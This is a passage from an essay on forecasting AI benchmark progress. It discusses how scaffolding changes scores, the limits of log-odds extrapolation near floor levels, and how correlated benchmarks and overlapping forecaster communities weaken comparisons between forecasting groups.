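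Scores also depend on the software around the model. With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' tests, while the best public set-up using the same model solved 62.2%. In log-odds, that difference is larger than a year and a half of progress on Ana's imaginary benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, models' scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the organisation improved its software and let models use more text. A trend that combines scores from different set-ups therefore partly reflects changes in the set-ups.

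The bottom of the curve is also hard to extrapolate from. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), accuracy can stay flat until models reach a certain level and only then start to climb. While the best score is zero, the log-odds are undefined and there is no trend to extend. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, guessing gives 25%, so the curve has to start there. Even a curve that fits early results well can mispredict later ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an S-curve that closely matched a model's accuracy early in training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, but was about 11 points too high much later in training.

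### How many independent tests there are

A single advance can raise scores on many benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which one underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two factors worked best for predicting a model's missing scores from its known ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast 40 benchmarks, and Ana expects faster progress on all of them. A company then releases a much better model, and Ana's forecast is closer on every benchmark. If the 40 questions were independent and the two forecasters equally good, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion. But if the release decided all 40 questions, Ana only needed to be right about whether it would come in time, and she could have had a 50% chance of guessing that correctly.

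Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the forecasting errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then the average error over *n* questions is about as informative as the average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 questions are worth about 4.5 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two, and adding another thousand questions would hardly help. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI progress. The 80% figure can't stand in for it, because it describes how scores differ between models, not how far forecasts miss.

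The cases in the first table are not independent either. When the June 2023 forecasts resolved, GPT-4 held the MMLU record and a version of it held the MATH record. GPT-4 was also released in time to affect the outcomes of the XPT's questions about 2024. Reasoning models later raised scores on the benchmarks in both the AI Digest survey and LEAP. The eight cases may therefore reflect only two or three major advances.

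The forecasters also overlap and draw on each other's forecasts. Eli Lifland entered the Hypermind contest, belonged to Samotsvety and helped run the AI Digest survey. Steinhardt adjusted his forecast after looking at Metaculus, and at least one XPT participant cited Steinhardt. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead many people to make the same mistake.

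This makes any ranking of the groups fragile. It explains why the 65-to-1 ratio in favour of the XPT's experts is far too high, and it weakens LEAP's evidence that experts and superforecasters are now equally good. The two results are compatible because each comes from a short period in which a few advances determined the answers to most of the AI questions.

More varied questions would provide more independent tests. The XPT's 38 resolved questions covered several subjects, and the groups tied on them, but many were about rare events that nearly everyone expected not to happen. LEAP's question about self-driving cars is a more promising test because experts and superforecasters disagree about it and the answer will depend on regulators as well as on how good the next models are.
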